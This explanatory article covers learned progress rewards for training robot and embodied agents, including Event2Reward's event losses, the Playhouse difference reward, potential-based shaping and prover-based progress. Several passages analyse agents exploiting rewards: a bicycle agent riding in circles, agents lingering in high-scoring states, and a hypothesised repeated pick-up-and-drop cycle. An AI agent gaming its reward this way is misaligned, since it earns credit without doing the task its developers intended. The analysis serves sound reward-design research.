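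### Adding marked events to time labels

Event2Reward combines time labels from clean successes with marked events from everything else. Nie and colleagues started with about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592. Of these, 17,929 were successes without any marked event, 7,663 were successes with at least one, and 46,958 were failures. The events fall into four categories:

- **Stall:** the robot makes no progress for a while and then continues.
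- **Regression and recovery:** the robot loses something it had achieved and later gets it back.
- **No further progress:** the robot never gets beyond a certain point before the recording ends.
- **Unrecovered regression:** the robot loses something it had achieved and doesn't get it back.

For each event, annotators mark the category, an interval, and a reference moment to compare it with. If the robot recovers, they also mark when. If a cup slips from the gripper, for example, the annotator only has to say that the robot was better off just before, and doesn't have to estimate a percentage.

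GPT-5.6 Sol first searches a whole recording for possible events and then examines the frames around each one more closely. A person annotates the same recording without seeing the model's answer. Their 87.56% agreement on 8,146 recordings, mentioned earlier, covers only the main category. Their start times for an event could still differ, and if the gap was at least 10% of the recording's length, the recording went to a third reviewer. Nie and colleagues also checked 800 of the 6,776 recordings that hadn't needed this review and corrected 26. That error rate is low for this kind of judgment, but achieving it required a person to annotate every recording.

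The reward model is a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. It receives the instruction, an image from the start, the five latest images and sometimes an image of the goal. It outputs a probability for each of 101 progress values from 0 to 1, and their average is the score $p$. A clean success provides the target

$$y_t = \frac{t-t_0}{t_S-t_0}$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the task and $t_S$ its completion. This fixes the ends of the scale, which an ordering loss leaves open. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the scene looks like the middle of a successful demonstration. It doesn't mean that half the work is done, because a demonstrator who spends a minute finding the cup and five seconds placing it will be past 0.9 before touching the shelf.

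Such a scale needs a task with a known start and end. In the Playhouse, someone would have to split each episode into separate requests and decide when the solver had completed each request.

Frames that take part in an event comparison get no time label. Their loss depends on the category, where $p_a$ is the score at the reference moment, $p_r$ the score at recovery, and $[z]_+$ means $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

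$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{stall}} &= \big[\,|p_t - p_a| - 0.02\,\big]_+^2 \\
L_{\text{recovered}} &= \big[\,p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\,\big]_+^2 \\
L_{\text{no further}} &= \big[\,p_t - p_a\,\big]_+^2 \\
L_{\text{unrecovered}} &= \big[\,p_t - p_a + 0.1\,\big]_+^2
\end{aligned}
$$

The margin $m$ is normally 0.1, but shrinks to half of the lower reference score when that score is below 0.2.

Suppose the model gives 0.60 just before the cup falls and 0.58 once it is on the floor. If the robot never picks it up again, the loss is $(0.58 - 0.60 + 0.1)^2 = 0.0064$, and it falls to zero once the score on the floor is 0.50 or lower. If the robot does pick it up and the model gives that moment 0.55, the score on the floor has to fall to 0.45 for the loss to reach zero. Widening the gap further doesn't reduce this loss, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows. But the margin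 of 0.1 was chosen by the developers, not measured by annotators, and it is the same for a dropped cup and a shattered one.

The loss for stalls resembles the Playhouse penalty on unmarked pairs, but it applies only where someone has confirmed that nothing happened, and it ignores differences of up to 0.02. Nie and colleagues also average the loss over the frames within an event and then over events, so a long setback doesn't count for more than a short one. In the Playhouse algorithm, a mark has more influence when the stretches on either side of it are long.

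Event2Reward still uses reversed and repeated frames, but in a smaller role. During pretraining, a second output predicts whether progress in the five latest images is rising, level or falling. Reversing the images does not change the progress target.

### Testing each kind of label

The earlier comparison of event labels with preferences between recordings was part of a larger experiment on four long manipulation tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on time labels, then continued training copies of it, each with different supervision. Each copy then provided the rewards for training new agents over about 1.2 million steps. The main measure is the area under the learning curve, or the agent's average success rate throughout training.

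The table also includes two measurements of the reward models themselves. The share of setbacks scored lower is how often a later frame scored below the reference moment in 46 recordings where the robot permanently lost progress. The range is the average difference between the highest and lowest score within a recording.

| Supervision | Mean area under the learning curve | Setbacks scored lower | Range of scores |
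|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 19.6% | 41.62% | 0.5928 |
| Time labels and preferences between recordings | 19.4% | 48.57% | 0.5676 |
| Event relations only | 8.3% | 58.86% | 0.0021 |
| Time labels and event relations | 36.7% | 54.47% | 0.5097 |

Agents trained without a learned reward reached 14.9%. Time labels alone improved on this only a little, and adding preferences to them didn't help. The preferences came from the same extra recordings as the event relations, so access to failures doesn't explain the difference. The sampling method doesn't explain it either, because the area was 19.1% when Nie and colleagues kept the sampling but switched off the loss for event relations.

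The results vary a lot between runs. On one of the four tasks, the combination of time labels and event relations had a mean area of 19.8% with a standard deviation of 26.3 points over five runs. Averaged over all four tasks, its lead over time labels alone is 17 points, or about three standard errors, so luck in training the agents is unlikely to explain it. However, all five runs used the same trained reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much results might vary between reward models trained with the same supervision.

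The improvement in the scores is also strikingly modest. Even with both kinds of label, the model failed to lower its score in about 46% of comparisons after a real loss of progress. This measure ignores the size of each change and covers only setbacks without a recovery, so it may miss something that helped the agents.

Training on event relations alone satisfied the most comparisons but produced the worst agents. The reward model's scores across all the test recordings lay between about 0.001 and 0.005. In one failed recording, the model correctly scored 15 of 16 later frames below the reference moment, but its highest and lowest scores differed by about 0.002. An agent rewarded for changes in this score gets almost nothing for progress, compared with a reward of 1 for success.

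The losses probably explain this collapse. Three of the four can only push a score down. The loss for stalls can push a score up, but only towards its reference, and Nie and colleagues block the gradient through the references, so no loss pushes those up or down. Without time labels, no loss stops the scores from sinking. As they sink, the margin for recovered setbacks shrinks too, while the unrecovered setbacks keep a penalty of about 0.01 that the model can hardly reduce. The model started this stage with a sensible scale learned from time labels and lost it within 2,000 updates.

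The Bradley-Terry loss has the opposite fault, letting the scale grow without limit. In both cases, the scale depends on the details of training unless a separate label fixes it. Multiplying the collapsed scores by about 240 would match the range of the combined model, but it would also enlarge every error by that factor. Nie and colleagues used a multiplier of 1 for every model, so their results don't show whether a rescaled version could have trained a good agent.

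## Turning the learned utility into a reward at each step

The reward model scores moments, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step from one moment to the next. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that reward is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$$

where $U_t$ is the network's output for the episode up to step $t$. In the cup example, the partly trained network gave the five moments the utilities $(0,\ 0.2,\ 1.2,\ 1.0,\ 0.5)$. If they were five consecutive observations, the agent would receive +0.2 for walking to the table, +1.0 for picking up the cup, −0.2 for carrying it towards the shelf and −0.5 for dropping it.

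These rewards add up to 0.5, which is the last utility minus the first. The same holds for any episode, because every utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign (a telescoping sum). Any constant added to $U$ also cancels.

### Simpler rewards that go wrong

A developer could also pay the agent $U$ itself at every step, or pay it for rises in $U$ without charging it for falls.

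| Step | Change in $U$ | $U$ itself | Rises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the table | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Picks up the cup | +1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Carries it towards the shelf | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Drops it | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

Using $U$ itself as the reward encourages the agent to linger. An agent that stands still with the cup in its hand receives 1.2 at every step. If finishing the task ends the episode, as it does in much robot training, finishing also ends these rewards. The arbitrary constant in $U$ also affects which behavior is best. If the network had learned the same utilities minus 2, every reward would be negative and the agent would do best to end the episode as soon as it could.

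Rewarding an agent for rises in utility without punishing it for falls encourages it to lose and regain the same progress repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

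Klassen shows why with a small example. Each step gives a reward of $-1$, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then earn $2 - 1 = 1$ together, and the agent can repeat them forever, whereas it can collect the 100 only once. If a step back also carries a penalty of 3, the round trip earns $2 - 4 = -2$, the same as without the bonus.

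### Adding progress to a task reward

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe in general. Take a task that already has a reward, and choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential. For every step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, add

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the task reward. The theorem states that exactly the same policies are optimal with and without $F$. This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the developer knows something more about the environment, any other kind of bonus could make a worse policy optimal.

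Adding up the discounted bonuses over $T$ steps shows why the theorem holds:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\big) = \gamma^T\Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

In a long episode, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero, so the sum approaches $-\Phi_0$, which the agent can't change because it can't change its starting state. From any later state $s$, shaping likewise lowers the value of every available action by $\Phi(s)$, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen notes that this is true under any policy, so shaping preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

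In an episode that ends early, $\gamma^T\Phi_T$ may be large, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to stop. Giving the final state a potential of zero removes the term. Nie and colleagues do this in Event2Reward, where the reward is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \beta\,\big(\gamma\,p_{t+1} - p_t\big)$$

Here $r_t^{\text{env}}$ is the task reward, $p$ is the progress score between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a weight, normally 1. Suppose the score is 0.90 just before the episode ends. If the robot succeeds and the task reward is 1, its last reward is $1 - 0.90 = 0.10$. If it fails permanently, its last reward is −0.90. In both cases the last step subtracts the progress reward accumulated earlier, so only the task reward distinguishes a good episode from a bad one.

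If the bonuses cancel, their benefit has to come from their timing. The robot gets a reward for a good grasp immediately instead of at the end of the task. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several standard algorithms, a learner that uses the potential to set its initial estimates of each action's value makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, and a bad guess takes time to unlearn but doesn't change what the agent is trying to learn.

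The best potential for a state is its value under the optimal policy. With that potential, the best action in any state has an expected reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent could judge an action by its next reward alone. Klassen describes simpler potentials in a grid world where a move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gives a reward of -1, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another version, the agent has to collect flags in a fixed order, and the potential is a handwritten progress score that depends on how many it has collected.

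*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned potential, $\Phi$, which comes from its hop-predicting network. The reward is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, plus 1 for finishing the task. Across ten simulated tasks, the final success rate was 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% with only the reward for finishing. The shaped agents needed 395 practice episodes to reach 80% of their final success rate, while the others needed 560. As the theory predicts, shaping sped up learning but hardly changed the final result. On eight real-robot tasks, the final success rates were 95.2% with shaping and 68.0% without, a much larger gap. The two agents in that comparison used different learning algorithms, so shaping may not explain the whole gap, but faster learning can raise the final score when practice time is short.

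Potential-based shaping isn't guaranteed to speed up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares it with ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot and finds only a marginal gain. The clearer advantage of shaping is its robustness to scaling. Doubling a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas doubling an ordinary bonus can make the agent neglect everything else.

The theorem also guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policies for the task reward the developer supplies. Tan and colleagues use the network's progress score to detect when the robot has finished, giving the reward of 1 whenever the score reaches 0.95. If the network gives 0.96 to a plug resting beside its socket, the robot gets the full reward for leaving it there, and shaping preserves that mistake. *ProgAgent* (2026), which also uses learned progress only as a potential, adds adversarial training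 to reduce false positives in states that look familiar but that the agent has never explored.

### What discounting leaves behind

The Playhouse reward, $U_{t+1} - U_t$, looks like a shaping term but lacks the $\gamma$, and there is no task reward for it to support. Splitting it in two shows what the missing factor does:

$$U_{t+1} - U_t = \big[\gamma\,U_{t+1} - U_t\big] + (1-\gamma)\,U_{t+1}$$

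The bracketed part is a potential-based shaping term, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The remainder acts as the task reward, which is $0.04\,U_{t+1}$ at every step with the team's discount factor of 0.96.

Four per cent sounds negligible, but it adds up. Over a long episode the return is

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t = -U_0 + (1-\gamma)\big(U_1 + \gamma\,U_2 + \gamma^2 U_3 + \dots\big)$$

The weights $(1-\gamma),\ (1-\gamma)\gamma,\ (1-\gamma)\gamma^2, \dots$ sum to 1, so the return is a weighted average of future utilities, minus the current utility. In the cup example, if $U$ stays at 0.5 after the drop, this formula gives 0.533. Discounting the four rewards directly gives the same number.

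A discount factor closer to 1 spreads this average over more steps without reducing its influence. With $\gamma = 0.96$, half the weight falls on the next 17 observations, or about 4.5 seconds. The Interactive Agents Team say they aim to raise $U$ from the start of the episode to its end. But with this discount, the agent learns to keep $U$ high over the next several seconds, and at the start of a five-minute episode, the end has practically no weight.

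The sum also means that a discounted difference reward has the same best policy as using $U$ itself as the reward, as long as the agent can't end the episode early. If it can, the best policies can differ. Under the difference reward, an episode that ends at some utility gets the same total reward as one that stays at that utility forever, so the agent loses nothing by finishing. With $U$ itself as the reward, finishing would stop the agent from collecting more.

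Lingering can still be the best choice when the next step is risky. Suppose a robot with a progress score of 0.8 can try to push a plug into its socket. Success takes the score to 1.0, and failure knocks the plug away, lowers the score to 0.3 and leaves no second chance. Ignoring the short delay, trying is worthwhile under the difference reward only if

$$0.2\,q > 0.5\,(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the chance of success. The robot should therefore leave the plug alone unless it expects to succeed more than 71% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a finished task plus potential-based shaping, any chance of success is better than never trying.

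Tan and colleagues call this the semantic trap. When they removed policy-invariant shaping from their system, average success on three real-robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robot tended to reach a good-enough state and stay there, much as the formula predicts. If the altered version also lost the reward for finishing, part of the drop would come from that loss rather than the missing $\gamma$.

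Putting the $\gamma$ back would not help in the Playhouse. Without a task reward, every policy would earn $-U_0$ and the agent would have nothing to learn from. Since no program could check whether arbitrary spoken requests had been carried out, $U$ had to define the goal as well as guide the agent towards it.

This makes errors in $U$ more serious than errors in a shaping potential, especially if they last. For example, the network might overrate some situation by 0.5.

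| How long the agent stays there | Extra return, difference reward with $\gamma = 0.96$ | Extra return, shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 observation | 0.02 | 0 |
| 25 observations | 0.32 | 0 |
| 75 observations | 0.48 | 0 |

A one-step error in $U$ has little effect because the agent loses almost all of the gain at the next step. If the error lasts as long as the agent holds a certain pose, the agent keeps almost all of the gain, which can make that pose worth seeking out. Under pure shaping, the same error could mislead the agent and slow early training, but the agent would eventually learn the right behavior from a correct task reward.

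Difference rewards are still used. Cao and colleagues reward each multi-step chunk of recorded robot actions with the discounted sum of its changes in predicted progress. Each change contains the same leftover term, so the robot's goal depends partly on the accuracy of the progress model.

### Picking up and dropping the same cup

If $U$ depended only on the current scene, an agent that picked up a cup and put it back would return to its earlier utility, and its rewards for the round trip would sum to zero before discounting. But the Playhouse network also uses its memory of the episode so far, so $U$ can change even if the room looks exactly as it did earlier.

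Say that each pick-up adds 1.0 to $U$ and each drop removes 0.5:

| Event | Start | Pick-up | Drop | Pick-up | Drop | Pick-up | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ afterwards | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Every cycle earns 0.5. After ten cycles the agent has earned 5.0, and the cup is on the floor.

These utilities agree with every label a rater would provide, because $U$ rises at each pick-up, falls at each drop and stays level in between. Comparing the start of a cycle with its end would expose the problem, but the training algorithm does not use that pair because it spans both positive and negative marks.

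This is a deduction from the loss, and the Interactive Agents Team did not report it happening. A later section covers other ways that agents have exploited learned rewards.

The cycle could even compete with doing the task. If the agent picks up the cup every 20 observations and drops it halfway through each cycle, its discounted return from the first pick-up onwards is

$$\frac{1.0 - 0.5\,\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{20}} \approx 1.20$$

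Picking up the cup and holding it earns 1.0. Picking it up and placing it on the shelf 40 observations later, for another 1.0, earns about 1.20. An agent would have no reason to place the cup on the shelf, apart from what it could earn on the next request.

It is less clear whether a trained network would assign such utilities. $U$ works somewhat like a running total, so a network that has learned to increase it for each completed request might also increase it for each pick-up. But in the largest-margin solution for the simple cup example, the rise and the fall were equal, so the cycle would earn nothing. Raters may also stop marking progress for a solver that has already dropped the cup three times.

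The agent also learns by imitating recordings of people, who rarely pick up and drop objects repeatedly, so this training should discourage the habit. A more direct remedy would be for raters to compare the moment before a pick-up with the moment after the drop. Even a few thousand of these comparisons would give the network some evidence about the cycle's net effect.

Potential-based shaping doesn't have this weakness, because the discounted bonuses telescope even when the potential depends on the whole episode so far. If the potential returns to zero at the end, later negative bonuses cancel everything the agent earned for picking up the cup. This works only if a separate task reward gives the agent a reason to do something else.

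### Scores with a ceiling

Keeping the score between 0 and 1 limits the total reward a robot can earn by repeating a cycle. Suppose a robot starts at 0.10, each pick-up adds 0.10 and each drop removes 0.05. After 16 cycles the score is 0.90, and the next pick-up takes it to 1.0. The robot has then earned 0.90 before discounting, and further cycling cannot increase that total. However, it has earned as much as it would have by finishing the task, without finishing it. Discounting favours doing the task, because a competent robot would finish in fewer steps.

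The hops in Robo-Dopamine make the gains shrink earlier, because each hop is a share of the distance left or of the progress made. If every pick-up is a hop of 0.2 and every drop a hop of −0.1, one cycle changes the progress $\Phi$ to

$$0.9\,\big(\Phi + 0.2\,(1-\Phi)\big) = 0.72\,\Phi + 0.18$$

If the score starts at zero, the score after each drop approaches 0.64 over repeated cycles but never exceeds it, which is still high when the cup is on the floor.

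Tan and colleagues reduce this build-up by averaging the accumulated score with two estimates that don't accumulate. One compares the current images with the start of the task, and the other with the goal. If both are correct for the cup on the floor, averaging removes two-thirds of any excess in the accumulated score at each step. They do this mainly to stop small prediction errors from building up in long recordings, but it should work equally well against cycles. Using only the accumulated score lowered average success from 85.0% to 70.0% in the same three-task experiment.

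Event2Reward has less to accumulate because, apart from the starting image, its network receives only recent images. After a few seconds, it can no longer distinguish a cup that the robot has dropped once from one that it has dropped ten times. This short memory is a drawback in tasks with several stages, because the network can't detect what happened earlier unless the scene shows it.

Neither a ceiling on the utility nor a short memory would suit the Playhouse very well. With utilities between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap is 1, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a probability of only 73%. An episode with 14 progress marks would leave about 0.07 of that range for each mark. A standard LSTM does limit the range of $U$ indirectly, because its outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the final layers have finite weights. But nobody chooses that limit, and it could be far above anything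 the agent would earn by doing the task. For open-ended requests, it would make more sense to restart a bounded score whenever the setter asks for something new, though the software would have to recognise when that happens.

### Progress as a change in the chance of success

So far, progress has meant that the task itself is in a better state. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define it as a change in the chance of success. They work with language models that solve mathematical problems line by line. Take a partial solution, let some policy complete it many times, and count how often the final answer is correct. Then add one more line and repeat the count. The progress made by that line is

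$$A^{\mu} = P_{\mu}(\text{correct after the line}) - P_{\mu}(\text{correct before it})$$

where $\mu$, the prover, is the policy that completes the solution. This is the advantage of writing that line, measured under the prover.

Using the policy in training as the prover adds no new information to the reward, because standard reinforcement learning already estimates how much each step raises that policy's chance of success. A very weak or very strong prover doesn't help either, because the weak one fails and the strong one succeeds whichever step it starts from. If a model merely restates the question, for example, a strong prover is just as likely to solve the problem as before, and the same may be true after a useful line.

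The most useful provers lie in between. Setlur and colleagues construct some by letting the policy in training make $K$ attempts and keeping the best. If a perfect checker picks the best attempt, a policy that succeeds with probability $p$ on one attempt yields a prover that succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For example, if one line leaves the policy with a 10% chance of success and another with 20%, the prover's chances are $1-0.9^K$ and $1-0.8^K$.

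| Attempts $K$ | After the worse line | After the better line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99.999% | 0.5 points |

With four attempts, the better line stands out much more clearly, but with fifty the difference almost disappears. Setlur and colleagues find the same pattern in practice, with the best results when $K$ is above 1 but not too large. A prover can be weaker than the policy it helps to train if it distinguishes good lines from bad ones and its ranking of them broadly matches the policy's. With such provers, reinforcement learning was five to six times as sample-efficient as with a reward for the final answer alone, and accuracy was more than 6% higher.

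Part of this benefit depends on how the reward enters training. If the policy received $A^{\mu}$ as an ordinary undiscounted reward, the terms would telescope over a whole solution to the final result, 1 or 0, minus the prover's chance of success at the start. This would only give the final result more weight. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each line with its own $A^{\mu}$, without adding the progress of later lines, and combine this with the usual credit for the final answer. The policy then gets more immediate feedback but loses the guarantee that comes with potential-based shaping, so a poor prover could push it towards worse solutions.

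Under this definition, the size of the setback from dropping the cup depends on how well the agent can recover. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time when it is holding the cup and 86% of the time when the cup is on the floor, dropping it lowers the agent's chance of success by 4 percentage points. A clumsier agent's chance might fall from 50% to 5%, a loss of 45 points. A Playhouse rater would give both the same regress mark, because the cup is on the floor either way.

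The chance of success has several advantages as a utility. It rises on steps that look like damage, such as taking down a wrong tower, if the right tower becomes more likely once the old one is gone. It also rises when the agent looks around, if that makes the agent more likely to find the cup. It determines how large a loss is compared with a gain, which labels of progress and regress do not. A utility based on the chance of success would return to roughly the same value after each pick-and-drop cycle, unless the agent had learned something or damaged the cup.

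However, the number depends on the policy. As the agent improves, a drop that used to ruin the attempt becomes a minor delay, so measurements from early in training go out of date unless the prover stays fixed. Progress of the task state doesn't change with the policy in this way, and people can judge it without knowing what the agent will do next.

Measuring the chance of success also requires many attempts from the same moment and a reliable way to check each result. Both are easy to arrange for a language model that solves mathematical problems. To measure how much one dropped cup lowered the chance of success in the Playhouse, someone would have to restore the room dozens of times and judge every attempt.

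## Training the agent on the reward, and what it gained

Training an agent with live human partners is slow because most reinforcement-learning algorithms need far more attempts than people would tolerate. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the agent practised against recordings instead, a method called setter-replay. The software picks a recorded episode, restores the room to its original layout, and replays everything the setter said and did, step by step. The agent takes the solver's place and acts freely, and the reward model scores the result.

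### Practising against a recording

A recorded setter can't respond, so an agent that asks a clarifying question may earn a reward for asking but never learns to use an answer. The next request also plays at its original time, whether or not the agent has finished the current one. The agent can only practise requests that somebody has already made.

The team also tried replacing the recording with a second network. They trained this network by behavioural cloning to give instructions as people do, then froze it and let the agent practise with it. The resulting agent did as well as one trained with setter-replay, both in live interaction and on an older, easier set of scenarios. It did significantly worse on a set in which people had tried to challenge the agent. A cloned setter probably makes mostly ordinary requests, which would give the agent little practice with hard ones.

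### The training update

The agent starts with the parameters of a cloned agent, so it can already navigate and carry out many requests. This also keeps its early behaviour close to what the reward model has learned to score.

The team added an output that estimates the value $V$ of the current situation and trained the agent with V-trace, an algorithm for practice spread over many computers. Those computers run slightly outdated copies of the policy, and V-trace corrects for the difference. For each action $a_t$, it changes the policy's parameters in the direction

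$$\rho_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma\,v_{t+1} - V_t\big)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a_t), \qquad \rho_t = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(a_t)}{\mu(a_t)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\mu$ is the copy that chose the action, and $v_{t+1}$ is a corrected estimate of the value at the next step. The cap on $\rho_t$ is usually 1, as here.

Suppose the agent is standing at the table, where $V_t = 0.3$, and picks up the cup for a reward of 1.0. If the next value is 0.2, the bracket is $1.0 + 0.96 \times 0.2 - 0.3 \approx 0.89$, so the update makes picking up the cup more likely. If the outdated copy chose this action with probability 0.2 and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.1, the update is half as strong as usual.

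The agent continues to imitate people throughout. Each batch combines 96 sequences of practice with 96 sequences from recordings of two human players, and the total loss is

$$L = L^{\text{BC}}_{\text{move}} + 5\,L^{\text{BC}}_{\text{lang}} + L^{\text{match}} + 0.5\,L^{\text{RL}}_{\text{move}} + 0.1\,L^{\text{RL}}_{\text{lang}} + L^{V} + 0.001\,\text{KL}$$

Here $L^{\text{match}}$ is the loss for matching images to dialogue, which the reward model also uses, and $L^V$ trains the value estimate. Imitation has twice the weight of reinforcement learning for movement and 50 times the weight for language. This gap suggests that the reward had much less influence over what the agent said than over how it moved, although weights on different losses aren't directly comparable.

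The last term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original cloned agent. The team found that only the decision of when to speak needed this penalty. If the cloned agent speaks at 1% of steps, the divergence is 0.04 per step when the new agent speaks at 5% of steps, and 1.6 when it speaks at 50%. The team don't explain why only this decision needed the penalty. One possible reason is that raters marked every utterance, so speaking nearly always changes $U$, and the agent could easily learn to chatter or to stay silent.

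### What the Playhouse agent gained

The learned reward per episode rose steadily during training and was similar on practised and held-out episodes. The agent therefore wasn't just memorising particular recordings. But the same reward model scored both sets, so the scores don't show whether people would prefer the agent's new behaviour.

Six programmed probe tasks tested whether the agent could go somewhere, lift an object, put one object next to another (the "Position" task), name a colour, count objects, and tell whether an object was present. The agent never received reward from these tasks, so they provided an independent check. On Position, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, but adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. The agent trained with reinforcement learning also beat the cloned agent on the other five tasks, and with 71 million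 parameters it beat a cloned agent with 165 million.

These comparisons rule out longer training and a larger network as explanations, but they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra human data. Through the reward model, the agent benefited from millions of marks, many of them on an agent's own mistakes, while the cloned agent only imitated recordings of two people. The team don't report testing how much a cloned agent would improve by imitating the co-pilots who took over and corrected it.

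For a more realistic test, the team took 162 scenarios from sessions in which people had tried to challenge the agent. The requests included building a tower from white objects and naming the colour of a nearby chest. Each agent continued every scenario ten times, so none had easier requests than the others. People judged each attempt a success or a failure. The agent trained with reinforcement learning succeeded significantly more often than both cloned agents, and it finished sooner.

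The team also trained an agent on the six probe tasks with their programmed rewards. It did well on the probes but poorly in the 162 scenarios, so a developer who relied on the probes alone would have chosen the wrong agent. This agent practised computer-generated instructions for six tasks, while the agent trained on the learned reward practised whatever people had asked for. Because the requests differed as well as the rewards, the comparison doesn't quite show that learned rewards are better than programmed ones. To separate the two effects, the team would need a programmed reward for arbitrary human requests, which nobody knows how to write.

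In live five-minute sessions, people judged 89% of the agent's interactions successful. The Interactive Agents Team put this at 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another, which implies a human rate of 96% or 97%. The agent therefore still failed about three times as often as a person. It again did better than the cloned agent and worked faster. Live sessions are closest to the intended use, but a setter can make requests harder or easier in response to the agent, so the 162 fixed scenarios give a cleaner comparison between agents.

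The team compared models of 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters. Larger models did better, and reinforcement learning improved on cloning at every size. The team enlarged the cloned agent, the reward model and the final agent together, so the results don't show whether a larger reward model would help a small agent.

The gains were smaller for answering questions than for following instructions. Part of the reason may be the low weight on reinforcement learning for language. Setter-replay also gives the agent no practice in conversation, and an answer of one or two words has few intermediate steps to reward for progress.

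### Building a better tower

The team also tested whether labels on the agent's new behaviour could improve the agent further on one task, building a tower. They asked setters to request towers, and the setters varied the objects and locations.

In the first round, people interacted with the cloned agent for 55,000 episodes. Annotators marked these episodes, and the team trained a reward model and then a new agent. In the second round, people interacted with this agent for another 66,000 episodes. The team trained a second reward model on the marks from both rounds and used it to train a second agent. Each new agent did better than the one before it on a separate set of tower scenarios, and the second scored higher than people did.

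Both agents started from the same cloned parameters, so the second didn't inherit skills the first had learned through practice, and its advantage had to come from the new data. But the second reward model had 121,000 episodes instead of 55,000, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having more labels and how much from labelling the new agent's behaviour. Annotating another 66,000 episodes of the original cloned agent would have helped separate the two effects.

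The result is encouraging, but it took a lot of labelling. If these episodes also lasted five minutes, two rounds on one task required about 10,000 hours of recordings. The experiment stopped after two rounds, so it gives little indication of how long the improvement would continue.

### Progress as the only reward in a simulated house

*Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a reward much like the Playhouse one. Its model, R²VLM, processes short video clips of a simulated household agent and keeps a written list of the steps the agent has finished. The model estimates progress from this list, and the agent's reward after each action is the change in that estimate.

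The researchers trained copies of a pretrained agent for 50,000 steps with different rewards. Each task had two to five steps.

| Reward during training | Steps completed per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.20 | 42% |
| 1 for each finished step | 2.02 | 42% |
| Progress according to a general vision-language model | 1.87 | 37% |
| Progress according to R²VLM | 2.45 | 50% |

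The comparison holds the agent and the training algorithm fixed, so it isolates the effect of the reward fairly well. The general vision-language model also gave frequent rewards, but the agent trained on them got worse, so frequent rewards alone weren't enough. R²VLM had the advantage of training on annotated expert videos from the same simulator.

The improvement is small, though. For tasks with two, three or four steps, every completion rate is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 tasks of each length. If so, the gain over the pretrained agent is six tasks. There was no gain on tasks with five steps, where every agent completed 23%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so luck could account for some of the difference.

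### Event2Reward on 40 simulated tasks

For many robot tasks, a program or a person can tell when the robot has succeeded. The learned reward then only has to make practice more efficient. Nie and colleagues tested Event2Reward in this role on all 40 tasks in four LIBERO suites. They compared it with two other progress models, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine, and with a sparse reward of 1 for success.

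Every agent started from π₀.₅, a pretrained policy that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Nie and colleagues first trained it on one demonstration of each task and then froze it. Reinforcement learning trained a second, smaller policy that corrects the actions:

$$A = A^{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta A$$

where each component of the correction $\Delta A$ lies between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, depending on the suite. The Playhouse agent stays close to human behaviour because it keeps imitating people. Here the limit on the correction keeps the robot close to what it learned from demonstrations.

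| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

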